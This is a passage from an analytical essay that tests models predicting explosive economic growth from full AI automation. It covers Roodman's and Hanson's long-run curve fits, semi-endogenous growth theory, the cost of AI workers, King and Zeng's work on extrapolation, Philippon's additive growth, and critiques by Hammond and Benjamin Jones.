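| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 10^−138 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 10^−43 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 10^−153 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 10^−69 |

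"Explosion" here means that output becomes infinite. The last two columns use GWP in 2019 as their starting point. Starting the data in 10,000 BCE avoids applying one set of constants to periods before and after the development of language. Using figures every ten years keeps ordinary booms and recessions from distorting the estimate. In the preferred version, the standard error is 0.05 for B and 8 years for the median explosion year.

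Roodman's model seems to fit past growth very well. When he simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual gross world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. The data also firmly reject a version with constant exponential growth. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an economic explosion possible rather than certain, but it hardly reduced the certainty.

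The probability is tiny because, when B is positive and δ is negative, output in this equation must eventually either reach infinity or dwindle towards zero. It cannot level off or settle into steady growth of 3%. In the preferred fit, decay is about 0.003% a year, and it outweighs the growth term only when GWP is below roughly $69 million, which would support about 170,000 people at subsistence. To avoid exploding, the economy would need enough bad luck to fall from $73.6 trillion to somewhere near that level. The chance of such a collapse within the model is 10^−69, but this doesn't measure the chance that the model is wrong to exclude steady growth. The estimate is also unstable, since changing which data points are included moves it by more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

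Roodman's margins of error cover the randomness of history and the uncertainty in his equation's four constants. Like von Foerster's, they don't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

#### Fitting the model only to earlier data

The comparison with the 40th and 60th percentiles is a weak test, because the model's constants were fitted to the same data that the simulated paths are compared with. Roodman also ran a stricter test, in which he fitted the model to the figures up to a given date, simulated 10,000 paths to the next date, and noted the real figure's percentile among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

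When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its projection. The probability of about 0.1 mentioned earlier is for a figure that extreme in either direction. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the faster growth of the preceding period. Roodman takes the three high values in a row as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

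Since 1960 the error has gone the other way, and Roodman describes the observations from then on as low. GWP grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s and by between 3.1% and 3.9% a year in each decade since. The economy grew more than fivefold from 1970 to 2019, which, with B at 0.55, should have made the growth rate about two and a half times as high.

The preferred constants don't match even the most recent data they were fitted to. They imply growth of 6% or 7% for an economy of the size reached in 2019, when actual growth was 2.9%. This can happen because the constants were fitted to twelve thousand years of data, most of which show growth speeding up, and recent decades are a small part of that period.

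Adding recent data has also moved the projected explosion later. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. With data up to 2019 it was 2047, so 19 more years of data delayed the date by 16 years. Using Bradford De Long's output estimates instead, again up to 2000, gave 2022, a year that passed without an explosion.

We calculate that a smooth path reaching infinity in 2047 with this value of B would have been growing at over 8% a year in 2025, compared with the International Monetary Fund's figure of 3.5%. A few slow years cannot refute a model in which chance plays a part, and Roodman treats the projection as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a timetable. But the shortfall began around 1960, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

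Roodman gives another reason not to take the timetable literally. In a separate simulation with several inputs, which he did not fit to the data, he added natural resources as an input that growing output used up. The economy still accelerated for thousands of years while resources were plentiful, but output collapsed as they ran out. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour, but it shows that past acceleration is compatible with very different futures.

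### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson dropped the idea of a single accelerating curve and proposed the model that comes closest to a step-change account. In Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, world output is the combined product of several "modes", each of which grows at its own constant rate. A fast mode starts out tiny and has no visible effect until it overtakes the slower one that has dominated so far. In the simplest version he adds the modes together:

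output = (size of hunting mode) + (size of farming mode) + (size of industrial mode) + …

Hanson's data were 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE, mostly from DeLong (1998), with newer population figures for the remote past. A sum of four exponentials fitted these data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, a few years after he wrote. The sum of exponentials fitted better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has three.

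One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years and a starting date of 1730, had no obvious meaning. Hanson suspected it was there only because a plain sum makes transitions too abrupt. He therefore tried a second version with three modes, in which an extra number controls how gradual each transition is:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new modes. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A very large a makes the switch almost instant, and an a near 0 spreads it over a long period. His best fit had a sharp transition from hunting to farming, with a = 2.4, and a very gradual one from farming to industry, with a = 0.094. The average error was 1.7%.

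| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that future transitions would resemble past ones. The doubling time had shortened by a factor of about 150 to 240 at each transition, if we count an earlier mode in which animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This forecast requires only one more acceleration, not an endless series. Hanson thought the new mode might begin within the next century, provided the economy can shift to a faster mode at all.

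At one doubling every two weeks, output would multiply by about 67 million in a year, far beyond the 30% threshold. But the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model, which the data barely constrain. When Hanson applied the same reasoning to the sum of four exponentials, he got possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The slowest of these means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive. The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their forecasts for the next mode differ by a factor of up to 160. An early announcement of the work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range from one month to four years and a transition within about 50 years.

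The timing of the next mode is no more certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as one of the previous three modes, the four-exponential version ends it in 1963, 2032 or 2066. Using the growth of animal brains as the guide gives 2162. Hanson's preferred version gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed by the time of his revision. Three or four past cases, one of them about brain size and not output, can't support a narrow estimate. The prediction that another mode will arrive within a century is still open and can't be clearly refuted before the end of this century.

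His preferred version makes one prediction that we can check sooner. It treats the late twentieth century as the middle of a slow shift towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and his formula implies that growth should have risen from about 4.9% a year in 1998 to 5.5% in 2020. On Roodman's figures, GWP grew by only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The comparison isn't exact, because De Long's series adds a rough allowance for the improving quality and variety of goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding this to the actual figure gives about 4.4%, which is still below the model's rate for 1998. Hanson's model, which is built from separate steps, has therefore also overestimated recent growth, though by much less than the hyperbolic models.

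### What a close fit left undecided

The hyperbolic fits give very different dates for infinity, even though each follows its own data closely over a long period.

| Quantity and source | Data end in | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population, von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2026 |
| Output, Hanson's hyperbola | 2000 | 2004 |
| Output, Roodman with De Long's figures | 2000 | 2022 |
| Output, Roodman | 2000 | 2031 |
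| Output, Roodman | 2019 | 2047 |
| Population, Roodman | 2019 | 2175 |

The first and last rows apply the same basic equation to world population. Adding six decades of data, changing the method and starting from an earlier date moved the projected year by almost 150 years, far more than the original margin of 5.5 years. Roodman's value of B for population is 0.56, about half of Kremer's.

The fits established that no single constant growth rate can describe the whole record and that growth was generally faster when the economy was larger, but they could not establish how growth behaves at rates the world has hardly experienced. GWP grew by more than 2% a year in only nine of the 35 intervals in Roodman's preferred data, and all nine end after 1870. The other 26 help determine the shape of the curve at growth rates of a fraction of a percent. The equation then extends that shape to growth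 of 10% and 30% a year, where there are no data to compare it with.

These curves have erred in both directions. A forecaster using Roodman's equation in 1700 would probably have predicted too little growth for the next two centuries, which included the largest acceleration in the record, and one using it in 1960 would have predicted too much. The curves' poor record is therefore a reason to widen the range of possible futures on both sides, but not by itself a reason to expect slow growth.

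Unlike the nineteenth-century underestimates, however, the overestimates since 1960 have an identifiable cause. The feedback from output to population weakened, and the hyperbolic equations have no term for that change. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this is why explosive growth did not occur, and suggests that AI might restore the feedback by turning money into researchers without waiting for births. His suggestion cannot be tested with a curve fitted to past population or output, because every researcher in that period was a person. Testing it requires a causal model with a separate term for labour.

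## Why growth models predict an explosion once machines can replace labour

In a modern economy, people can invest output in more machines but not in more workers. Davidson uses laptops to show how this limits growth. The first laptops make people more productive, but eventually everyone has one and nobody is left to use additional ones. If machines could also do the work of the people who use them, investment would no longer run into that limit.

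### When growth feeds on itself

Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a production rule for an economy in which machines can do everything:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, including machine workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. The usual argument for β = 1 is replication. If every factory and its machine workers were copied, the copies should produce as much as the originals, and both can use the same designs. β would be lower if the copies and originals had to share something fixed, such as land.

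The second equation describes research:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

Here R is spending on research and c is a constant. λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when spending rises, and φ measures how much harder they become to find as technology advances. If φ is above 0, a constant research budget produces slower and slower progress.

Suppose output doubles and people keep investing the same fractions of it in capital and research. Capital, K, eventually doubles. Research spending, R, also doubles, which speeds up progress until technology, A, is so advanced that progress slows to its earlier rate. By then A^φ has risen in the same proportion as R^λ, so A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Together, the increases in capital and technology can raise output to 2^(λ/φ + β) times its original level.

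If λ/φ + β is above 1, doubling output provides enough investment to more than double it again, and growth is hyperbolic. If the sum is exactly 1, the economy can grow at a constant rate. If it is below 1, each round of investment yields less than the one before, and growth slows.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States, which means research spending has to rise almost ninefold to double the level of technology. Growth is then hyperbolic if β is above 0.68. If β is 1, β + λ/φ is 1.32, and doubling output leads to inputs that can produce 2.5 times the original output, compared with 1.89 times if β is 0.6 and the sum is 0.92.

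Today β is well below the threshold, because people, unlike machines, cannot be accumulated. Capital receives about a third of income, and in standard models an input's share of income equals its exponent, so the sum is about 0.65. β would still be below the threshold if machines did all the research but people did the rest of the work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

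A fixed supply of land wouldn't by itself prevent hyperbolic growth. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%, which implies a β of about 0.95 under full automation. Hyperbolic growth would then only require λ/φ to exceed 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate for the United States. Land matters more in a version of the model where technology advances at a constant rate regardless of research spending. In that version, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the income share of inputs that investment cannot increase. If that share falls from 67% to 5%, long-run growth rises from 2% a year to about 27%, just short of explosive.

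Hyperbolic growth can also take a long time to become explosive. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's model eventually rises in proportion to output to the power of only 0.24. Starting from 3%, growth would take about 120 years to reach 30%, and the economy would by then be about 13,000 times larger. Starting from 10%, it would take less than 30 years. Whether growth becomes explosive this century therefore depends heavily on the growth rate just after full automation, which the condition on λ/φ + β does not determine.

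### How cheap a machine worker has to be

The initial speed of growth depends most on the cost of machine workers. In the simplest case in Trammell and Korinek's review, machines can replace people one for one and can also build more machines. If each machine builds one copy of itself a year, the stock doubles every year without any new ideas. If technology also improves, the machines might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

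Erdil and Besiroglu attach prices to this process in a second model, which also holds technology fixed. Its production rule is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L now counts human and AI workers together and K is other capital. They choose A to match the US economy of 2019, which produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. People save a fraction s of output. Long-run growth is fastest if they spend 70% of their savings on AI workers and 30% on other capital.

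Suppose an AI worker costs $15,000 and people save 20% of output. They would save $4 trillion in the first year and spend $2.8 trillion of it on AI workers. That would buy about 187 million of them, more than the whole human workforce. As workers became plentiful relative to equipment, each one would add less, and growth would settle at

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

where c is now the cost of an AI worker in dollars. For growth of at least 30% a year, c must be no higher than s^(10/7) × $150,000. With s at 0.2, this limit is about $15,000, so the example only just qualifies. The table shows how much the result depends on the two numbers.

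| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 302% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $37,500 | 16% | 32% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |

The $15,000 figure is a 2023 estimate of the cost of a hypothetical AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu started from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. They then estimated what that much computing cost on the H100, the leading data-centre chip of the time, assuming AI software as efficient as the brain. But their chip figures also support a higher cost. A $30,000 chip running at 40% of capacity does the work of about 1.6 brains, so the chip costs about $19,000 per worker. Adding the three years of energy they assume would double this to $37,500, and growth would then be 16%. At the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates,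 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price.

There doesn't seem to be a newer published estimate of this cost. At the time of the original estimate, the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years. If that continued until 2026, $15,000 would have fallen to about $6,500 and $150,000 to about $65,000. With a saving rate of 20%, those prices give growth of 54% and 11%. The new prices are extrapolations, and they are still subject to all the uncertainty about the brain in the original figures.

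The calculation leaves out several other costs, including any rise in chip prices caused by the added demand. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world could have run at most 100 million such workers, and the first year's purchases in the example would have required nearly twice that capacity. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. An industrial welding robot cost roughly $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%.

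The formula also assumes that wear is negligible. If AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value a year, which is roughly right for a chip that lasts three years, people would have to save 40% of output to keep growth at 30%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays in investment slow growth but don't stop it. In their equation, a typical delay of three years lowers 30% growth to about 19%. They call this effect small compared with the other uncertainties, which is fair, but it moves their main example below the threshold.

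Another problem is who would consume the extra output. If the human population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many people to feed and house. AI workers don't buy food or houses, so the same number of people would each have to consume far more, which may be hard without new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would raise its output by orders of magnitude with existing technology.

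Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the result because it needs so many simplifications. The model does show that explosive growth needs no new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek add that full automation might not even require the machines to get cheaper. If machines that can do all work can be built at some cost, and technology keeps raising wages, people will eventually cost more than the machines. However, the argument does not establish when this would happen, and it could take a very long time.

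### Why growth first accelerated and then held steady

The prediction would deserve little attention if the same theory could not explain the past. The leading candidate is the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995. It uses the research equation above, but R is the number of researchers, which ultimately depends on the size of the population. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^φ, so

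growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of the number of researchers

With λ/φ at 0.32 and the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. Better technology also leads to more capital per worker, which brings growth in output per person to about 1.8%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth in output per person would gradually fade.

According to Davidson, until about 1880 higher output increased the population, which fed back into this equation and accelerated growth. After the demographic transition, the number of researchers still grew, but output no longer determined how fast, and growth settled at a fairly constant rate. Full automation would restore the feedback, with higher output increasing the number of AI systems instead of the number of people.

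Erdil and Besiroglu add that the model explains why growth has never been much faster, because it ties growth to how quickly humans can reproduce. If researchers are a constant share of the population, the figures above imply that total output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, which implies output growth of a little over 3%. Output actually grew 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1970, so catch-up growth or a rising share of researchers has to explain the difference.

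The early acceleration is harder to reproduce than this account suggests. In a Malthusian economy, the same equations produce acceleration only if λ/φ is larger than the exponent on land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that this exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in England after 1760. With λ/φ at 0.32, Bloom's estimate for the modern United States, growth would accelerate only after that fall. The model can still explain an earlier acceleration if ideas used to be easier to find, but modern US data cannot establish that they were.

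In Roodman's figures, US population growth fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s, but growth in output per person hardly changed. If growth in output per person ultimately depends on population growth, it should have slowed too.

Defenders of the model reply that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth and more than 80% to better education, a rising share of researchers worldwide and a better match between people and jobs. In an earlier calculation that Davidson cites, Jones and John Fernald attribute 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of researchers and 20% to education. Davidson adds that research takes time to affect output, and that growth in the richest countries does seem to have slowed since about 2000.

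This is a reasonable defence for the decades it covers, but those calculations begin in 1950, well over a century after population growth began to slow. It also requires several unrelated trends to have offset slower population growth closely enough to keep growth roughly constant, which looks like a coincidence. Davidson calls the US record weak evidence against the model. If the defence is right, growth should slow this century unless something else increases research, because the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%. Davidson cites a projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen in which output per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year up to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

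Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. In that case, restoring the feedback from output to labour might achieve less than the model predicts. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition was probably the main cause. Several growth models imply that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with the steep diminishing returns that researchers have experienced. The 0.32 already reflects those returns, but it would be too high for an automated economy if ideas became even harder to find at a much larger scale of research.

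### How growth theories fared on new data

Economists have rarely been able to test growth theories on data that did not help shape them, and the theories did badly in the clearest such test. In influential models from around 1990, ideas did not get harder to find (φ = 0), so the growth rate of technology should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers.

Jones tested this prediction in his 1995 paper *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Huang recounts in *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development* that the resources devoted to research kept increasing after the Second World War, so these models predicted rising growth. The number of researchers multiplied, but growth did not rise. Later figures in Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* show US output per person growing by 2.50% a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.82% from 1973 to 1995 and 2.13% from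 1995 to 2007.

The 1995 paper also describes a hypothetical economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to US output per person since 1880 and uses it to forecast 1987. The forecast would have been off by only about 5%. Over those 58 years, any permanent changes in the growth rate must have been small or have largely cancelled out.

The models that failed included the strongest version of the case for explosive growth. In this version, φ is 0, so λ/φ is infinite and any feedback from output to research makes growth hyperbolic. Jones's test ruled it out for the modern United States. The version with λ/φ at 0.32 is much weaker but still predicts hyperbolic growth under full automation. However, Jones designed the semi-endogenous model to fit the result of his test, so its agreement with those decades is not independent evidence for the model.

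Attempts to compare the semi-endogenous model with rival theories have been less decisive. In one rival theory, firms develop more kinds of products as the population grows and spread researchers more thinly among them, so a larger research workforce need not speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two studies that favour the semi-endogenous model, but Davidson finds that such comparisons often conflict, perhaps because too many other things affect growth. He is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of workers. If those theories are right, adding machine workers might have less effect on growth.

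Kremer's comparison of isolated societies tests the older part of the mechanism, in which population responded to output. Davidson reports that the five regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by luck only once in 120 times. But the regions differed in other ways, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals for farming as well as more people.

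Roodman fitted his model, which assumes that output still raises all inputs, to French output per person. Every figure after 1870 fell below the median prediction. We would expect this if the feedback through population had stopped working, but also if the model had been wrong about the cause of growth all along.

None of this evidence comes from an economy in which investment could increase labour quickly. Trammell and Korinek describe labour and capital today as complements, with an elasticity of substitution no higher than 1. The model's prediction relies on machines becoming much closer substitutes for people. The table separates the parts of the model that have some historical evidence from those that full automation would introduce.

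| Part of the model | Status | Evidence so far | What full automation would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment increases the stock of machines | Observed | Ordinary investment in modern economies | The stock would have to grow far faster |
| More research improves technology, with diminishing returns | Observed for human researchers | US estimate of λ/φ at about 0.32 | Machines would do the research, on a much larger scale |
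| Copying all workers and equipment doubles output | Partly observed | The replication argument, and growth with human workers | The copied workers would be machines |
| More output leads to more labour | Observed before about 1880 | Population growth through births, over generations | Firms could build workers within months or years |
| Machines can replace people in nearly all tasks | New | Labour and capital are complements today | They would become close substitutes |
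| An AI worker costs little enough for 30% growth | New | A 2023 estimate from chip prices and guesses about the brain | The cost would be a market price, including any robot body |
| World output grows by 30% a year | New | Highest average in the long-run record is 4.9%, from 1950 to 1970 | Growth would be about six times that peak |

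## Reasons the models could fail outside the conditions they were tested in

Two models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different predictions for conditions outside it. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) calls this model dependence. One of its examples is the effect of inflation on US presidents' approval ratings. With past data, a researcher could estimate fairly reliably how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation would also give an answer for a rise of 200 points, but that answer would depend almost entirely on whether the researcher had fitted a straight line or a slight curve, and the data can't show which is right.

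For two models that agree at the centre of the data, King and Zeng prove that

gap between predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

where L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes of the two models. This is an upper limit, so distant predictions may still agree, but they have more and more room to differ. The proof assumes that neither model reaches infinity at a finite distance. Hyperbolic growth does exactly that when we plot output against time, so its disagreement with a slower model has no upper limit. Ordinary margins of error, like von Foerster's 5.5 years, don't reveal the problem.

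King and Zeng also offer a test of whether a prediction lies outside the data. With one explanatory variable, a prediction lies inside the data if the variable's value is between the lowest and highest observed. With two, we can plot each observation as a point and stretch a rubber band around the points. Predictions for points inside the band are interpolations, and those for points outside it are extrapolations. Mathematicians call the enclosed region the convex hull, and it has an equivalent for any number of variables. The test uses only the explanatory variables, not the outcome, so the result applies to every model with the same explanatory variables.

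A combination of conditions can be new even if each of them is familiar. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. Their data included many autocracies, but none that resembled Canada closely enough in other respects, so the question was outside the convex hull of the data. The same question about Poland in 1990 was inside it. When they switched every full democracy in the data to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases were inside the hull, although political scientists had been estimating the effects of democracy for decades.

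No economy on record has had machines that could do nearly all tasks, so full automation is outside the data on that variable alone. The prediction of explosive growth could still be correct. According to King and Zeng, better data or better theory can help with such a question, but a better-fitting model can't. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), they also granted that their test may be too strict for someone whose untestable assumptions happen to be correct. The replication argument, that copies of every factory and worker should produce as much as the originals, is an untestable assumption. It is plausible, but the prediction has to rely on it where a forecast would normally rely on data.

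### A rival model that fits modern growth

Economists usually assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount. If we set US productivity in 1947 to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. That increase was 2.45% of the 1947 level but less than 1% of the 2019 level.

The table shows how long the two rules can look alike. It compares Philippon's straight line with an exponential curve we drew through the line's values for 1947 and 1983.

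| Year | Constant amount | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1965 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 2001 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 3.54 |

The additive and exponential curves never differ by more than about 5% before 1983, but by 2019 they differ by 28%. In a similar comparison with real data, Philippon fitted both models to the years up to 1983, where they fitted about equally well, and used them to forecast productivity from 1984 to 2019. Actual productivity stayed close to the additive forecast and fell well short of the exponential one. In data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

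Under additive growth, output per person still rises by larger and larger amounts, because better technology also leads to more capital per worker. But the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, whereas in explosive growth it would rise.

The longer record doesn't follow a single straight line, however. Philippon finds that the yearly increment jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which he links to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In the United States it more than tripled around 1933. He therefore suggests a version in which growth is additive within an era but has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of switching to a new increment. At those odds, the chance of at least one switch by 2100 is between about 31% and 52%. The increments after the three past jumps were 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.26% of productivity at the time. For output per person to grow 30% a year, the increment would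 have to be about 21% of productivity, more than six times the largest of these.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) assigned each of the two models a starting probability and updated it according to how well the model forecast US productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 could not distinguish the models, partly because of the jump in the 1930s. By 2022 the additive model had a probability close to 1, even when the starting probabilities strongly favoured the exponential one. The test compared only these two models, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the data would not reject models that curve upwards more gently than an exponential. They are also more cautious in the abstract of their later working paper than in the earlier version, claiming direct evidence of additive growth only for the United States.

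Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), uses Philippon's result to argue against explosive growth. He expects AI to raise the yearly increment, perhaps dramatically, but thinks growth would then slow again as the economy approached its new limits.

Additive growth in the past doesn't imply this, though. In Philippon's research equation, the increment depends on the number of researchers, and he notes that it wouldn't stay constant if their number grew. In the previous section's notation, his equation has φ = 1. If λ is 0.32, doubling research spending then raises the increment by about 25%, and full automation produces hyperbolic growth whenever β is above 0.68, as before. An explosion through research is impossible only if extra research hardly raises the increment. The post-war record gives some support for this, because the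 number of researchers multiplied while the increment stayed flat. But even if this is true, it doesn't affect the argument from cheap AI workers, which assumes no improvement in technology.

Philippon's model is therefore a stronger alternative as a description of the past than as a forecast for an automated economy. It still shows that the usual equations can become inaccurate within a few decades, even without a new kind of worker.

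### What agreement among growth models is worth

Erdil and Besiroglu find that explosive growth follows from models with increasing, constant and even decreasing returns to scale, and that it still occurs when investment is delayed. They argue that this consistency strengthens the case for explosive growth. It does rule out some errors. For example, the prediction can't depend on machines doing research, because the model with fixed technology also produces it.

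Agreement among models can't test an assumption they all share. In the models described so far, there are always buyers for extra output, investment can increase nearly every input that matters, and a much larger economy follows the same rules as a smaller one. If any of these assumptions fails under full automation, all the models will fail together. Suppose the shared assumptions have a 60% chance of being right, and the models are no guide if the assumptions are wrong. Adding more models that share the assumptions can't raise that 60%, however many of them agree. King and Zeng warn that researchers usually compare whichever models are convenient, such as versions of one equation with different control variables, and so leave out some that could well give a different answer.

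Hammond criticizes the structure these models share. In the simplest growth models of this type, growth is steady only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1, and he calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of this "knife-edge". The criticism is fair for those simple models but less so for Erdil and Besiroglu's, where any β above 0.68 produces explosive growth. That is a wide range, and they think existing estimates of returns to scale are well above the threshold.

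Hammond's better point is that the figure of 0.32 for λ/φ comes from human researchers at the present scale of research. He expects it to fall towards zero unless a major technological breakthrough occurs. If only land were fixed, it could fall to 0.05 without ending hyperbolic growth, but if β is 0.8, it could fall only to 0.2. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that returns to research may decline, but they think this alone is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, again because cheap AI workers could produce such growth without new ideas.

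Hammond also doubts that adding workers would achieve much. He points to Qatar, where migrant labour is so plentiful that each extra worker adds very little. But the models add other capital along with workers. In the example with AI workers, 30% of investment goes to other capital, so the new workers have equipment to use. Qatar better illustrates what would happen if the supply of equipment, sites or managers could not keep up with the number of workers.

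### How fast an economy can rebuild itself

Hammond thinks China's sustained growth of about 10% a year is a poor precedent for 30% because China started from a low base. He compares this to a car, whose passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. Erdil and Besiroglu had pointed out that AI could also help to build the new capital. That help would be a difference from China's case, but it is also part of what the models are supposed to predict, so it isn't independent evidence that construction could go so fast.

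The other precedent is the tenfold rise in world growth, from 0.3% to 3%. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones finds this precedent tenuous because the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite, which would seem to make any growth rate possible. He thinks the record shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

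Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds. He also suggested using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that the ratio does not prove too much.

Davidson's example is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth merely because it sounds extreme. It doesn't make a further tenfold rise in the growth rate likely, because Davidson chose a date just before the greatest acceleration on record. An economist who in 1960 predicted another tenfold rise would have been wrong for more than sixty years so far.

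Benjamin Jones's more practical worry is how much would need to be replaced. After 25 years of 30% growth, income per person would be about 700 times higher. By comparison, the average American's income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. More aeroplanes, for instance, could not improve travel that much. It would take a different kind of transport with new infrastructure, and existing airports and aircraft would lose their value. Their owners, and workers such as pilots, would have good reason to resist.

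Davidson answered that much of the growth could come without new infrastructure. World output per person was about $10,000 a year when he wrote, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth, and much of the new output could be services such as medical advice, teaching and therapy. Jones replied that this would mostly be poor countries catching up. He said they have been slow to adopt existing technology because of corruption, insecure property rights and conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought some of the gap also came from a shortage of skilled labour, which AI could fill more directly.

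Davidson answered that political resistance might delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently. He argued that if one region allowed full automation, others would copy it or that region would come to dominate world output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain as a precedent. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, it tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But this example concerns barriers between countries, so it is weaker evidence about whether doctors, lawyers or public employees could slow the use of AI within each country, which was Jones's concern.

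The disagreement is partly about how long explosive growth could last. Jones considers 30% growth before 2100 very unlikely, but he told Davidson that a limited period of it, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Hammond also doubts that 30% growth could last. A short period of 30% growth would still count as explosive, even if both are right to doubt that it would be sustained.

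### The tasks that machines leave behind

A fast-improving technology can transform an industry without much effect on the whole economy. Benjamin Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such progress made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent. The cost of computation has also fallen very quickly for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated. As the things we are good at making become cheap, we spend more of our income on everything else. Charles Jones, whom Hammond quotes, concludes that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call the effect of these weak links on growth the Baumol effect.

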